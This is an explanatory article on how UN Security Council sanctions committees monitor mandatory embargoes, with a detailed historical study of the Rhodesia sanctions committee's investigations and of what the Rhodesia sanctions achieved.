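# Monitoring committees for mandatory sanctions and embargoes

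## What a mandatory embargo is and what its committee does

A mandatory embargo is an order from the United Nations Security Council that obliges every member state to stop selling certain goods to a named target, or to stop buying them from it. The target can be a country, an armed group or a list of people, and the goods have included rifles, crude oil, diamonds and charcoal. Embargoes are one kind of mandatory sanction, along with asset freezes and travel bans. Diplomats call all the measures against one target a sanctions regime.

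The Security Council has 15 member states. Five (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent and can each veto a resolution, while the other ten serve two-year terms. The Council created a committee for the Southern Rhodesia sanctions in 1968, and since then it has usually set one up for each sanctions regime to find out whether governments obey.

### The legal basis

The system rests on three articles of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty. Article 41 lets the Security Council order measures short of armed force, including the interruption of trade. Under Article 25, member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so the decisions of this 15-member body bind all 193 states. Article 29 allows the Council to set up the subsidiary bodies it needs. Sanctions committees are among the most active of these, according to Kapoor's Harvard Law School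 guide, *A Primer on Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (2024).

The Council can also recommend an embargo without making it mandatory, as it did against South Africa in 1963 and against Southern Rhodesia in 1965, the year the colony's white minority government declared independence from Britain. Rhodesia faced mandatory measures by 1968, and South Africa did in 1977. They were the only two targets of mandatory sanctions during the Cold War, according to *In Hindsight*, a 2023 survey by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. A government that keeps trading under a voluntary embargo breaks no obligation, but under a mandatory one it breaches the Charter, even if it has never sat on the Council and dislikes the policy.

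Unlike a mandatory embargo, a state's own export controls, such as the US rules on the sale of advanced AI chips, come from one government, which writes the rules, grants the licences and prosecutes offenders under its own law. Other governments have no duty under the Charter to help it. The Council has combined the two approaches once, in resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliged all states to maintain domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and assigned a committee to oversee the result.

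Some mandatory measures lapse unless the Council renews them, while others remain in force until it repeals them. The Yemen regime contains both kinds. In November 2026 the Council extended the regime's asset freezes and travel bans by a year, but the arms embargo on the Houthi movement, which dates from 2015, has no expiry date, as Gulf News' *UN Security Council renews sanctions on Yemen's Houthis* explains. Any permanent member can end a time-limited measure by vetoing its renewal, as Russia did with the Mali regime in August 2023, and can keep an open-ended embargo in force by vetoing its repeal.

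Short renewals give the Council more time to decide. It extended the Sudan measures by one month in September 2026, and in October it extended them again, only until 11 December. The United States wanted to widen the arms embargo from the Darfur region to the whole country, and Sudan objected, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council approves another technical rollover of Sudan sanctions* (2026).

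### The count in late 2026

The number of regimes has barely changed in years, although the Council's members now disagree about how to count them. Kapoor found 14 in June 2024, each with its own committee. Nine expert groups served ten of those committees, as one group covers both the Taliban committee and the committee on Islamic State and Al-Qaida. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs gives the same figures in *The Changing Face of UN Sanctions*, a page it seems to have written in the second half of 2025.

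Iran is not among the 14. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany invoked a clause of the 2015 nuclear deal which, on their reading, restored the earlier UN sanctions on Iran and the committee that had run them. Russia and China reject this and hold that those sanctions ended for good in October 2025. Assuming the Council has since closed none of the others, the total in late 2026 is 15 regimes and 15 committees by the Western count, and 14 of each by the Russian and Chinese count.

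Nine expert groups were active during the year. Seven committees discussed reports from their experts between March and June, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council later extended the Sudan panel and, on 30 November, the panel on the Somali group Al-Shabaab (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews mandate of expert panel assisting Al-Shabaab Sanctions Committee*, 2026). A tenth group, for Iran, never started work. Russia and China rejected eight candidates for it and vetoed the renewal of its mandate on 17 September (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). The committees for Guinea-Bissau, Iraq, Lebanon and North Korea have no experts.

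### Inside a committee

A sanctions committee has the same 15 member states as the Security Council but a different voting rule. The Council adopts a resolution with nine votes if no permanent member vetoes it. In a committee, every member has a veto, including the elected ones (Security Council Report, *Sanctions Committees*, 2006).

The committee handles much of its business without meeting. Under the "no objection procedure", the chair circulates a proposal, for instance to exempt a humanitarian shipment or add a smuggler to the sanctions list, and it takes effect unless a member objects within a fixed number of days. This makes routine work quick but also makes obstruction easy. In May 2023 the expert panel on the Central African Republic reported that certain transfers of Russian weapons and aircraft to the country had not met the committee's notification rules. In August Russia placed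 a six-month hold on appointments to the panel. Security Council Report noted in its survey that the panel could not function late that year.

Even the choice of chairs requires agreement among all 15 Council members. A chair runs the meetings, briefs the Council and handles requests to add or remove names; by custom the job goes to an elected member. The Council could not fill these posts for 2026 because Russia and China would not accept a list that included the Iran committee and Western members would not accept one without it. By July this was the longest gap since the Council began recording the appointments in 1979, and the posts were still vacant in mid-September. The Council's president, who changes each month, has stood in as caretaker. Urgent casework continued; for example, the Islamic State and Al-Qaida committee amended its list on 4 September (United Nations press release, 2026).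 Other work stopped, including experts' briefings to their committees between reports. Security Council Report adds that some members preferred to keep activity to a minimum, since normal business would have eased the pressure to settle.

Outsiders see little of the committees' work because committees normally meet in private and not all of them publish an annual report. Outgoing chairs have therefore briefed the Council at the end of each year since December 2002. Security Council Report's *December 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) treats this practice as one of the main sources of transparency. The UN Secretariat provides continuity as the diplomats on the committees rotate. Its staff give the committees technical and administrative help and support the expert panels throughout their mandates.

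Small Arms Survey's *UN sanctions and arms embargoes* describes the committee's formal tasks as monitoring what member states do, identifying violations, recommending follow-up to the Council and keeping the lists of sanctioned persons and entities. A committee has no court and no inspectors with a right of entry, so it cannot search a ship, fine a company or charge a broker. The strongest step it can take by itself is to list someone, and a listing has effect only when banks freeze the accounts and border officers refuse entry.

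National governments therefore do all the enforcement. Each state has to turn the Council's order into domestic law, and then its customs officers stop the cargo and its courts punish the exporter. In Mauritius, a national secretariat must give public notice of any change to the UN lists within 24 hours, according to the Bank of Mauritius. *United Nations Security Council sanctions*, a trade reference page from Goods Across Borders, contrasts EU members, which adopt UN measures within days, with states that delay or under-enforce them, but it cites no figures on this. The resolution of 30 November on Al-Shabaab authorises maritime interdiction for another year and relies on member states to send the ships.

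### From a tip to a courtroom

A suspected violation usually comes to light through a small piece of information, such as a cargo manifest passed on by an intelligence service or a photograph of crate markings taken by an expert on a field visit. Neither a committee nor its panel can compel anyone to hand over evidence, so both depend on public sources and on whatever governments choose to share. A state with good intelligence can therefore prevent a case against a friendly country from starting by withholding what it knows.

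If the tip looks sound, the panel or the committee writes to the governments of the country where the goods were made, the country whose flag the ship flew and the country whose port it used. A committee without experts has to write the letter itself, and any of its 15 members can object to it. Even after a letter is sent, governments may not reply. Kapoor cites the North Korea panel, which reported in 2016 that about 40% of its requests to member states had gone unanswered. A government that does reply may send only part of what the investigators asked for, and they can't subpoena the rest.

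The experts then report their findings to the committee, sometimes bluntly. In May 2026 the Libya panel described continuous breaches of the arms embargo, found five states in violation (Belarus, Egypt, Italy, Pakistan and Türkiye) and named three people as personally responsible, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). But these findings do not oblige anyone to act. The committee or the Council decides whether to list a person or recommend new measures, and early accounts of the panels, which Kapoor summarises, suggest that members typically did not act on the experts' recommendations. The Libya case shows one reason why, since Pakistan held a Council seat in 2026 and therefore had a seat and a veto on the committee that received the report.

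The last step is prosecution, which only a state with jurisdiction over the offender can bring. A panel's report may give prosecutors a start, but panels follow flexible, ad hoc rules of evidence, so prosecutors will usually have to build the case again for a criminal court. A government deceived by a private smuggler has good reason to do this, but a government that sent the weapons itself is being asked to investigate its own conduct.

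The steps need not all happen in order. A customs officer who finds embargoed goods can seize them and start a prosecution without hearing from the committee, and the duty to do so remains even when the committee is blocked. After the September veto, Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions on Iran still bound every member state. Russia and China deny that any are in force. A blocked committee or a missing panel does remove the cross-border inquiry and the publicity, which matter most where a national authority is unwilling to investigate.

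### Three measures of success

People who argue about whether an embargo "worked" are often talking about different things. State compliance is whether governments pass, apply and enforce the rules the embargo requires, and the evidence for it includes laws, seizures and convictions. Effect on supply is how far the embargo cuts the flow of goods to the target or raises their price, which trade records and price data help measure. Effect on conduct is whether the embargo makes the target change its policy or behaviour. This is the hardest to judge because it requires estimating what the target would have done without the embargo.

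An invented country buys 100 helicopter engines a year, ten from each of ten supplier countries, at $1 million apiece, and uses the helicopters against rebel villages. The Council bans the sale of engines. Nine suppliers pass laws, check cargoes, jail two brokers and stop selling. The tenth ignores the ban, raises its sales from 10 engines to 85 and charges $1.3 million for each. State compliance is high, at nine governments in ten, but the target still gets 85% of its engines, at a 30% markup. A year later the tenth supplier gives in. Only five smuggled engines now arrive, at $4 million each, and most of the fleet is grounded. The embargo has cut supply by 95%, but it has had no effect on the country's conduct, because the army now shells the villages with artillery instead.

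The UN's categories only partly match these measures. DPPA distinguishes sanctions that coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by cutting off resources, or signal disapproval. Coercion corresponds closely to effect on conduct. Constraint corresponds roughly to effect on supply, although a target that loses a supply may not be constrained if it finds a substitute, as the artillery example shows. State compliance has no counterpart in DPPA's scheme, which covers only the target, but it is the most direct test for a monitoring committee because the committee writes to governments.

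Liberia shows how easily compliance with sanctions can be confused with evidence that the sanctions caused it. DPPA presents the case as an often-cited success. The Council lifted its ban on Liberian diamonds in 2007, after the government had cooperated with an international scheme against the trade in "conflict diamonds", and ended the whole regime in 2016. This record shows that Liberia did what the Council had asked, but it is weaker evidence that the sanctions were the cause, because the civil war had ended in 2003 and the newly elected government that took office in 2006 had its own reasons to want a clean diamond trade.

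## How the Rhodesia committee traced suspected violations

The Security Council set up the Rhodesia committee on 29 May 1968 in paragraph 20 of resolution 253, which also banned nearly all trade with the colony. The committee was to examine the Secretary-General's reports on how states were applying the sanctions. It could also ask any government for more information about its country's trade, or about dealings by its nationals that might evade the sanctions, and everything it did about suspect cargoes depended on this power. In March 1970, paragraph 21 of resolution 277 added the task of working out how states could apply the sanctions better and advising the Council. Both paragraphs appear in the UN Security Council's *Seventh Report of the Security Council Committee* (1975).

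The Rhodesia committee first met on 28 October 1968 and decided that day to meet in private, avoid votes and refer any disagreements to the Security Council. It was smaller at first than sanctions committees are now. In April 1970 it had seven members, according to the UN Security Council's *Third Report of the Committee* (1970), but by 1974 it included the whole Council.

### From a British note to a published file

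A case began when someone, usually the British government, told the committee about a deal. Britain was still the colony's legal administering power, and resolution 277 asked it to pass on what it learned. Case 212, in the UN Security Council's *Eighth Report of the Security Council Committee* (1976), is typical. On 9 July 1975 Britain sent the committee a note, a formal diplomatic letter, about a ship called the *Gerd Wesch*. Britain said that in February the ship had loaded ferrochrome, an alloy used to make stainless steel, at Lourenço Marques (now Maputo) in Mozambique. It named the Rhodesian seller, the buyer in São Paulo and the West German shipowner. It said the information had "sufficient reliability to merit further investigation" but did not give its source.

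On 18 July letters went to Brazil and West Germany, enclosing the British note and asking for comments. UN staff drafted such letters, and since 1973 the committee had used the no-objection procedure to approve them without a meeting.

West Germany answered on 19 August that the ship had been on charter to a South African company since early 1974, that the owner had no influence over the cargo, and that the captain could not investigate where it came from. Only the charterer could do that, and South Africa openly defied the sanctions. Brazil did not answer. The committee sent it a reminder on 29 September, named it on a public list of late repliers on 4 November and sent a second reminder on 2 December. The case was still open when the reporting year ended on 15 December. The committee printed the substance of the correspondence in its annual report, including the names of the ship and the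 companies.

Case 116 took more than four years to complete. On 31 March 1971 Britain reported chrome ores and concentrates aboard the *Rotenfels*. The Netherlands investigated and submitted its findings by July. West Germany later mentioned 81.5 tons of ferrochrome that had gone to Austria, and in May 1975 Austria confirmed that two of its steelmakers had bought the metal. They had bought it as a South African product from a European trader at the Austrian border, and neither its quality nor its papers had made them suspicious. They promised to ask their suppliers for specific assurances in future.

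With no further questions to ask, the committee sent all three governments its standard closing note on 19 June 1975. It wrote that it was "not satisfied" that there had been no breach and would record that it had too little information to decide. It then set the case aside. The Netherlands replied that its inquiry had ended too long ago to reopen. West Germany complained that the committee had taken so long to answer a note of December 1972 that further investigation was practically impossible, and it objected to having to disprove an "unsubstantiated suspicion". The committee took note of both letters, but nobody had established whether the metal was Rhodesian.

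The same procedure could work well. In April 1974 Britain reported a shipment of spare parts for sewing or knitting machines. By September West Germany had found a supplier in Eislingen, and it credited the committee's information. It reported a fine of 5,000 marks in January 1975 and said in June that two more companies were being punished. The suspect in this case was within reach of a government willing to prosecute, while the people who knew where the *Gerd Wesch*'s cargo came from were in South Africa, Mozambique and Rhodesia.

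### What the 286 cases were about

By December 1975 the committee had opened 286 cases. It had reclassified two and closed 17 by the end of 1974, leaving 267 for 1975, and it closed eight more that year. The eighth report lists all 267 by subject, with the source of each. The table below is based on a count of these entries.

| Subject | Cases | Opened on a British note alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ores, metals and alloys | 69 | 67 |
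| Imports declared by the United States | 38 | 0 |
| Sport and other competitions | 29 | 0 |
| Tobacco | 18 | 18 |
| Transport equipment | 16 | 12 |
| Sugar | 15 | 15 |
| Cereals | 14 | 14 |
| Meat | 11 | 11 |
| Tips from individuals and organisations | 11 | 0 |
| Fertilisers and ammonia | 10 | 9 |
| Machinery | 8 | 7 |
| Tourism | 6 | 0 |
| Banking and insurance | 5 | 3 |
| Textiles | 3 | 3 |
| Fuels | 2 | 2 |
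| Cotton | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **267** | **168** |

The totals are a poor guide to the volume of forbidden trade. One of the American cases covers nine ships, while another concerns a karate coach's visit to France. The committee pursued sports cases because it thought the regime was using sport to win international recognition. Some cases involved no completed deal. Case 204 began with news that Rhodesian companies were looking for more than 5,000 tons of farm chemicals, and the committee responded by warning every government.

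As the last column shows, Britain supplied the tip in every tobacco, sugar, cereal and meat case and in all but two of the metals cases, where the tips came from Somalia. The list therefore partly reflects what British officials could find out and chose to pass on. Violations on routes they did not watch would rarely have appeared in it. The committee knew this was a weakness and said in its third report that it was "highly desirable" for more members to report suspected sanctions-breaking.

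No report classifies all the cases by outcome. The best early breakdown covers 34 mineral cases the committee had examined by mid-1970. In five, West Germany admitted that the graphite was Rhodesian but said a 1964 contract covered it. In 12 more, governments released the cargo because its commercial papers named South Africa or, in one case, Mozambique. In eight, governments reported finding no irregularity or no evidence of Rhodesian origin, and the committee asked to see the papers. In one, Japan received copper concentrates on the *Eizan Maru* with a certificate of Mozambican origin, judged the evidence insufficient and returned the shipment. Britain's note in that case is dated 4 June 1969, and the Secretary-General had thanked Japan by 30 September. The remaining cases were pending.

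Later reports identify the cases the committee closed, but closure is a poor measure of success. The committee could close a case because a government had produced convincing documents, as Iraq did over a tobacco shipment, or had changed its policy, as Australia did when it stopped allowing wheat exports to Rhodesia. The Eislingen case stayed open even after the fines.

Convictions are better evidence, and the committee listed five sets of them in its eighth report. Three relate to numbered cases, one involving the machine parts and two involving tobacco imports into the Netherlands. The committee may have played no part in the other two. Britain fined a manufacturer for sending compressors to the docks for export to Rhodesia, and a Munich court jailed a man who had advertised for "safari participants" but was recruiting soldiers.

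### Tips from outside government

On 4 September 1973 the committee appealed to private individuals and non-governmental organisations for information. It put the resulting cases in a separate series with the prefix INGO. According to the UN Security Council's *Sixth Report of the Security Council Committee* (1974), the first two concerned the World Ploughing Championships and an Amsterdam trading company called Zephyr. The Dutch anti-apartheid movement had supplied the information on Zephyr. In June 1974 an Amsterdam court fined the company's two managers 10,000 guilders each for trading in Rhodesian tobacco.

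At a hearing in 1974, church activists from New York told the committee that international airlines still had agreements with Air Rhodesia to handle each other's passengers and cargo. More than 30 governments later reported that they had made these agreements ineffective. A Belgian group reported that a new company, Cargo Air Transport, planned to fly goods to Rhodesia. The Belgian authorities intervened, and the company gave up its plan to register. Its aircraft then left for Amsterdam, where a Gabonese airline that the committee was already investigating reportedly took control of it.

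Private informants were best at tracing business done in the open. Five of the 11 INGO cases open in 1975 were about tours and travel, which firms have to advertise. Shipments of ore were much harder for outsiders to trace, and giving information from inside Rhodesia was dangerous. The committee noted in its seventh report that a man named McIntosh, who had supplied information on the financing of the Rhodesian steel company, received a 14-year prison sentence. In 1975 it offered to keep the sources of such information confidential.

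### Proving where a cargo came from

Rhodesia had no coast, so its exports travelled by rail through South Africa or Mozambique, which Portugal ruled until June 1975. Neither South Africa nor Portugal enforced the sanctions. South Africa and Mozambique exported some of the same goods as Rhodesia, so a trader could pass off Rhodesian chrome as South African, or Rhodesian tobacco as Mozambican, by changing the shipping papers.

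The usual document was a certificate of origin, in which a recognised body stated where goods came from. This body was often a chamber of commerce, which might only witness a declaration by the trader. Some certificates were forged. In 1969 Italy seized 250 tons of Rhodesian tobacco at Venice and Trieste that had travelled under two false certificates, one in the name of Malawi's chamber of commerce and the other in the name of the British consulate in Beira.

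In September 1969 the committee sent all governments a memorandum on what else customs officers should look for. By 1973 it was telling them that chamber of commerce certificates from South Africa or the Portuguese authorities were not sufficient proof, and neither were bills of lading, the receipts a carrier issues for cargo. Many governments went on accepting these documents.

West German customs officers tried to follow this advice in case 108, which concerned minerals aboard the *Schönfels* in 1970. They asked for papers beyond the certificates from Johannesburg, but the South African seller refused to provide railway or customs documents, citing normal commercial practice. It instead produced a Mozambican certificate dated 1973, three years after the voyage, which covered mainly chromium ore, although the British tip had been about nickel. When the committee objected, West Germany asked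 where anyone had obtained the documents the committee recommended, a fair question because the people who held them had good reason to refuse.

The American cases gave the committee an unusual check on these certificates. From 1972, a US law allowed companies to import Rhodesian minerals, and the American government reported the cargoes as Rhodesian. Yet when Canada investigated a Montreal shipping firm that had handled some of them, it found certificates naming South Africa as the origin. An importer has little reason to claim a forbidden origin falsely, so the certificates were probably wrong. Canada called them "suspect" but concluded that it could not prosecute without conclusive proof of where the goods came from. Proof of origin was also lacking in Greece, where a court in 1974 acquitted three men over sugar carried on the *Evangelos M* after a witness testified that nobody had yet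 established where it came from.

The type of goods sometimes indicated whether a shipment was Rhodesian. Cyprus once held up three tons of cashew kernels that had arrived from southern Africa with weak documentation, and the committee's chairman wrote back that Rhodesia was not known to export cashews. Britain argued that any new shipment of petalite, a lithium ore, was probably Rhodesian, because Rhodesia was by far the largest source in the region and the old stocks at Beira had run out. Chemical analysis was another option. In 1974 the committee sent Japan a list of experts who could test a mineral cargo, but Japan replied that the mineral had already been processed.

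A real mine could also be used to support a false claim of origin. In 1968 a South African company bought a copper mine in Mozambique that had been idle for six or seven years because it was unprofitable. The mine reopened the following August, and Britain told the committee it understood the purpose was to disguise the origin of Rhodesian copper.

### Reading the trade statistics

The UN Secretariat examined trade statistics rather than individual ships. It collected trade returns from governments and compared them with one another and with Rhodesia's published totals. The Rhodesian government still announced how much it exported but had stopped saying where the goods went.

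Among other techniques, the committee compared one country's recorded exports with its partners' recorded imports, a method economists now call mirror statistics. In a hypothetical example, Mozambique's customs service records tobacco exports of 4,000 tons, while its customers record imports of 9,000 tons from Mozambique. The extra 5,000 tons may be Rhodesian tobacco falsely declared as Mozambican.

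The comparison needs several corrections:

- **Freight.** Exporting countries usually value goods at the port of departure, while importing countries add freight and insurance. If these cost $100 a ton, they explain $900,000 of the $5.9 million difference in value. Comparing weights avoids the problem.
- **Time lags.** If 600 tons left Mozambique in December and arrived in January, the two sides recorded them in different years.
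- **Re-exports.** If one customer resold 900 tons to another and both recorded them as Mozambican, the import total counts them twice.

After these corrections 3,500 tons still need an explanation.

The committee used the method as early as November 1968, when Britain pointed out that 12 countries' recorded tobacco imports from Mozambique did not match Mozambique's official export figures. The Secretary-General wrote to all 12, and nine had replied by mid-1969. He then asked every UN member for its import figures and asked Portugal for Mozambique's export figures. According to the third report, Portugal never replied.

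That report also contains the clearest estimate of Rhodesia's hidden trade. The Secretariat put the country's exports in 1968 at $256 million. It estimated that South Africa had bought $80 million of this, and it found another $75 million in the statistics of other trading partners. The remaining $100 million or so had reached world markets without being recorded as Rhodesian, probably under false certificates of origin. The Secretariat could trace only $44 million of the country's $290 million in imports. The rest had come from or through neighbouring countries.

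The $100 million comes from subtracting two figures from a third, so it includes the errors in all three. Britain put Rhodesia's exports that year at $237 million, which would reduce the gap to about $82 million after the same two deductions. Either way, around a third or more of the country's exports were unaccounted for.

Mirror statistics also miss some kinds of evasion. If Mozambique's customs officers had recorded Rhodesian tobacco as a local export, the two sets of figures would have agreed. A lorry sold to a South African dealer and driven north would appear as an ordinary sale to South Africa. Goods that neither side records, such as smuggled ones, create no discrepancy. A discrepancy also does not identify a ship or a company, so it is not enough to start a prosecution. The committee could still use it to question a government about its own trade records, and in 1973 the Council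 approved a recommendation that the Secretary-General put such questions to states and publish the answers.

### Slow replies, consensus and the committee's repairs

The committee complained in 1970 that many replies were late or incomplete. In response, it first decided to publish individual cases once the governments concerned had had a chance to comment, and to issue press statements about successful detections. From 1973 it gave governments two months to answer and published the names of those that did not, in lists meant to appear quarterly. In 1975 it added a third reminder, warning that it would report the matter to the Security Council.

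These measures helped a little. Spain appeared on the list in March 1975 and replied in June, but said only that it had found no evidence against a cargo of ferrochrome. It was harder to get replies from Liberia and Panama, where many shipowners register their vessels. Each received a special letter in 1974 covering all its outstanding cases, but both were back on the list the next year. At the end of 1974 the committee was waiting for overdue replies from 12 governments, and a year later from 15.

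The committee's own work sped up. In 1972 it examined 45 cases and sent 75 letters, not counting circulars to all members and routine reminders. In 1974, with the new procedure for sending letters without a meeting, it examined 125 cases and sent 269 letters, according to the seventh report.

Even prompt replies could be useless if a government had no power over the deal. Switzerland, which was not then a UN member, explained in 1974 that its law gave it no control over contracts signed in Switzerland for goods that never entered the country. Other governments had made similar arguments about dealings outside their territory. The committee obtained and circulated an opinion from the UN's Legal Counsel, after which several states said they would apply the sanctions to their nationals abroad as well as at home.

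The need for consensus limited the committee more, because it protected the committee's own members. When a private informant complained that Britain and France were granting landing rights to South African flights that stopped in Rhodesia, the members could not agree on whether this broke the sanctions, so they moved the question to a separate report on widening the sanctions. The committee had also not sent its members written inquiries, since they could answer aloud in its closed meetings. Some delegations thought answering aloud put more pressure on a government. Others wanted equal treatment and a record that would outlast a member's term, and in 1975 the committee agreed to send its members written notes, as it did with other governments.

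The members also disagreed about whether the committee should focus on tracing individual shipments. The Soviet Union argued in 1975 that the committee was overwhelmed by detail. It wanted a small working group to handle the cases so that the full committee could look at open violations, the companies that came up most often and extending sanctions to South Africa. Britain and the United States replied that cases were the committee's main business. Both sides had interests at stake, as most tips came from Britain and the best-documented open violations were American.

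The Soviet complaint had some force, because the same South African and Mozambican papers had repeatedly hindered the committee's inquiries. The obvious remedy was to put pressure on South Africa and Portugal themselves, but the committee could not agree to recommend it. In 1970, Nepal and the Soviet Union had proposed extending sanctions to both countries, and the committee printed their proposals as appendices to its third report. The committee did not approve the working group either. France, Italy, Japan, Sweden and the United States opposed it or saw no need for it, and the committee settled on meeting every week, with three of every five meetings for cases and two for general questions.

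## What sanctions achieved in Rhodesia

In January 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, predicted that sanctions would end the Rhodesian rebellion in weeks rather than months. Ian Smith's white minority government held out until late 1979, but the prediction had some basis. In 1965 exports made up about 40% of the colony's national income, tobacco made up about 30% of its exports, and Britain and Zambia bought nearly half of what it sold, according to *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia* (Mlambo, 2005). The British government expected a sharp fall in trade to cause severe hardship and so put pressure on the white electorate, according to the CIA's *The Republic of Rhodesia*.

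In December 1966 the Security Council imposed its first mandatory sanctions on Rhodesia, banning purchases of its main exports and sales to it of arms, vehicles, aircraft and oil. In May 1968 the Council extended the ban to nearly all trade.

### State compliance

Most governments promised to comply, but South Africa and Portugal openly refused. South Africa held that the dispute was a domestic matter between Britain and its colony. According to Mlambo's *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance*, its leaders also feared that success in Rhodesia would set a precedent for sanctions against apartheid. In 1968 the UN General Assembly called for action to make both countries comply. Britain and the United States voted against that resolution and opposed every later attempt to extend the sanctions, so South Africa and Portugal, which controlled Rhodesia's routes to the sea, kept them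 open without penalty.

In 1971 the United States Congress authorized a breach of the sanctions by passing the Byrd Amendment, a clause in a military procurement law that let American companies import strategic materials from Rhodesia. Its supporters argued that the United States would otherwise depend on the Soviet Union for chrome. Imports under the amendment began in January 1972 and reached about $150 million by October 1976, mostly chrome ore, ferrochrome and nickel, according to *Implementation of Economic Sanctions Against Rhodesia*, a report by the head of the US audit office (Staats, 1977). An attempt to repeal the amendment failed in the House of Representatives, and the imports remained legal until 18 March 1977, when a new law allowed the president's sanctions orders to override it.

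American imports under the Byrd Amendment were small compared with the attention they drew, at about 5% of Rhodesia's exports over the period. In 1974, Rhodesia's undeclared exports through neighbouring countries were worth about 15 times as much as the declared American imports. The amendment may have done more harm by weakening enforcement in the United States. A Commerce Department official listed it among the reasons his office did so little about Rhodesia, since American importers were legally buying from the country whose trade he was supposed to stop.

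Staats found little enthusiasm elsewhere in Washington. The Treasury office in charge of imports and payments had three investigators, who had looked into 72 alleged violations since 1967. The Commerce Department, in charge of exports, had investigated about 57 and closed 33 for lack of evidence or grounds to continue. Prosecutors won some cases. Two companies that had conspired to build a $50 million fertiliser plant in Rhodesia pleaded guilty and paid fines totalling $125,000, or 0.25 per cent of the plant's price.

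The gaps in the law probably mattered more than the shortage of staff. The Treasury claimed no authority over the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, so a South African subsidiary could supply Rhodesia as long as no American managers, goods or money were involved. South African secrecy law gave the subsidiary a reason not to tell its parent company where the goods went. The Treasury also declined to go further than other UN members because it thought this would be unfair to American business. If every government takes that position, none will be stricter than the least strict one.

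Britain's record on oil was worse, because its government knew what was happening and denied it. In 1976 an American church group published evidence that the South African subsidiaries of Mobil, Caltex, Total, Shell and BP had supplied Rhodesia's oil since 1965. Britain assured the sanctions committee that neither Shell nor BP had taken part, directly or indirectly. A second exposé, by Martin Bailey in March 1977, led the government to set up an inquiry under the lawyer Thomas Bingham.

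The Bingham report of 1978, as Mlambo summarises it, found that Shell and BP had supplied Rhodesia with fuel for most of the period. From December 1966 Shell Mozambique, which was subject to British law because it was registered in London, sold fuel to a South African middleman, who sold it on to the Rhodesian state buyer. In January 1968 the companies arranged for the French company Total to deliver the fuel to Rhodesia, and for Shell and BP to repay Total with the same amount. A British minister, George Thomson, accepted this at meetings in February 1968 and February 1969. The arrangement allowed the government to say that no British oil was reaching Rhodesia, although Rhodesia was no worse off. By the time Mozambique became independent, the two companies had supplied about two million tons, nearly a fifth of Rhodesia's needs, while a British naval patrol kept oil out of the port of Beira.

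Britain did punish smaller offenders, prosecuting 34 companies for breaking the sanctions between 1965 and 1978, according to Mlambo. Other countries were even laxer. Switzerland refused to be bound by the sanctions, citing its neutrality, and became a financial centre for evading them. France voted for the sanctions, but Rhodesia's air force flew at least 50 French-made Alouette helicopters during the rebellion.

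### Effect on supply

No single source gives Rhodesia's output and trade for the whole period, so the table below combines several. Empty cells mean that none of them gives a figure.

| Year | Change in output | Exports ($m) | Imports ($m) | Tobacco exports (thousand tons) | Asbestos exports (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | – | 399 | – | 87.0 | 126.7 |
| 1966 | about −2% | 249 | 237 | 48.0 | 88.6 |
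| 1967 | +8.6% | 247 | 262 | 27.8 | 116.5 |
| 1968 | – | 256 | 290 | 21.0 | 107.7 |
| 1969 | +10.6% | – | – | 27.8 | 123.5 |
| 1970 | +4.8% | – | – | 32.8 | 120.9 |
| 1971 | +10.0% | 380 | – | 28.3 | 114.9 |
| 1972 | – | 474 | – | 33.0 | 104.2 |
| 1973 | – | 625 | 480 | 39.5 | 150.2 |
| 1974 | – | 600 | 515 | 20.0 | 246.6 |
| 1975 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1976 | −3% | – | – | – | – |
| 1977 | −7% | – | – | – | – |
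| 1978 | over 12% below 1975 | – | – | – | – |
| 1979 | – | – | – | – | – |

The export totals for 1965 to 1967 come from the United Nations and exclude gold. Those for 1968 are the UN Secretariat's estimates. Output and imports for 1966 and 1967 come from *1967 'Boom Year' For Rhodesia*, a newspaper account of the Rhodesian finance minister's survey. Those imports are converted at $2.80 to the Rhodesian pound, the rate that the UN's export totals imply. The growth rates for 1969 to 1971 and the exports for 1971 come from *Rhodesia* (Hoogvelt and Child, 1973). Those exports are converted at $1.40 to the Rhodesian dollar, which was worth half the old pound. The exports for 1972 and the changes from 1976 on are from Mlambo. The other trade figures for 1973 and 1974 and both commodity columns are UN estimates that Staats reprinted.

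Exports fell by 38% in 1966, but output fell by only about 2%. Smith's government had prepared by declaring independence after farmers had sold the year's tobacco crop and by first moving more than half of its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach. It then stopped repaying more than £160 million of British and World Bank loans that Britain had guaranteed. A quarter of the country's industrial capacity was idle in 1965, so factories could quickly start replacing imports. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), the CIA reported in June 1968 that the sanctions were having no significant effect.

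Growth averaged about 8% a year from 1967 to 1974, according to Mlambo. Part of the rise in exports after 1971 came from higher world prices rather than from selling more goods.

Rhodesia almost disappeared from other countries' trade returns, so a government that relied on its own customs figures would have thought the embargo almost complete. Countries reporting to the United Nations recorded sales to Rhodesia of $187 million in 1965 and about $54 million in 1967. A later United Nations count, which put the 1965 figure at $215 million, found about $8 million in the first half of 1969. In 1974 Rhodesia imported $515 million of goods, of which the reporting countries recorded $20 million. South Africa and its customs partners supplied an estimated $230 million, and no country recorded the remaining $265 million as trade with Rhodesia.

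Sanctions hurt Rhodesia's tobacco industry. After 1966, estimated tobacco exports never reached half of their 1965 level. Output fell from 110 million kilograms in the 1965/66 season to 60 million in 1969/70, and the number of tobacco farmers fell from 2,800 to 1,600. But asbestos exports were close to their old level by 1967 and may have doubled by 1974. The 1974 figure is doubtful because the UN derived it from mirror statistics, and any undercounting of South Africa's own exports would have inflated it. A likely reason tobacco suffered more, according to Hoogvelt and Child, is that buyers could recognise Rhodesian tobacco more easily than Rhodesian minerals.

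Evasion also cost Rhodesia money, since it had to sell at a discount and buy at a premium through middlemen. No source here measures the discount or the premium separately. Hoogvelt and Child report that the country's terms of trade, the amount of imports that a given amount of exports can buy, had worsened by about 15% since 1965. An 8% discount on exports and an 8% premium on imports would together produce that decline. On exports of $380 million, the loss would be about $57 million a year, though some of it could have come from changes in world prices unrelated to sanctions.

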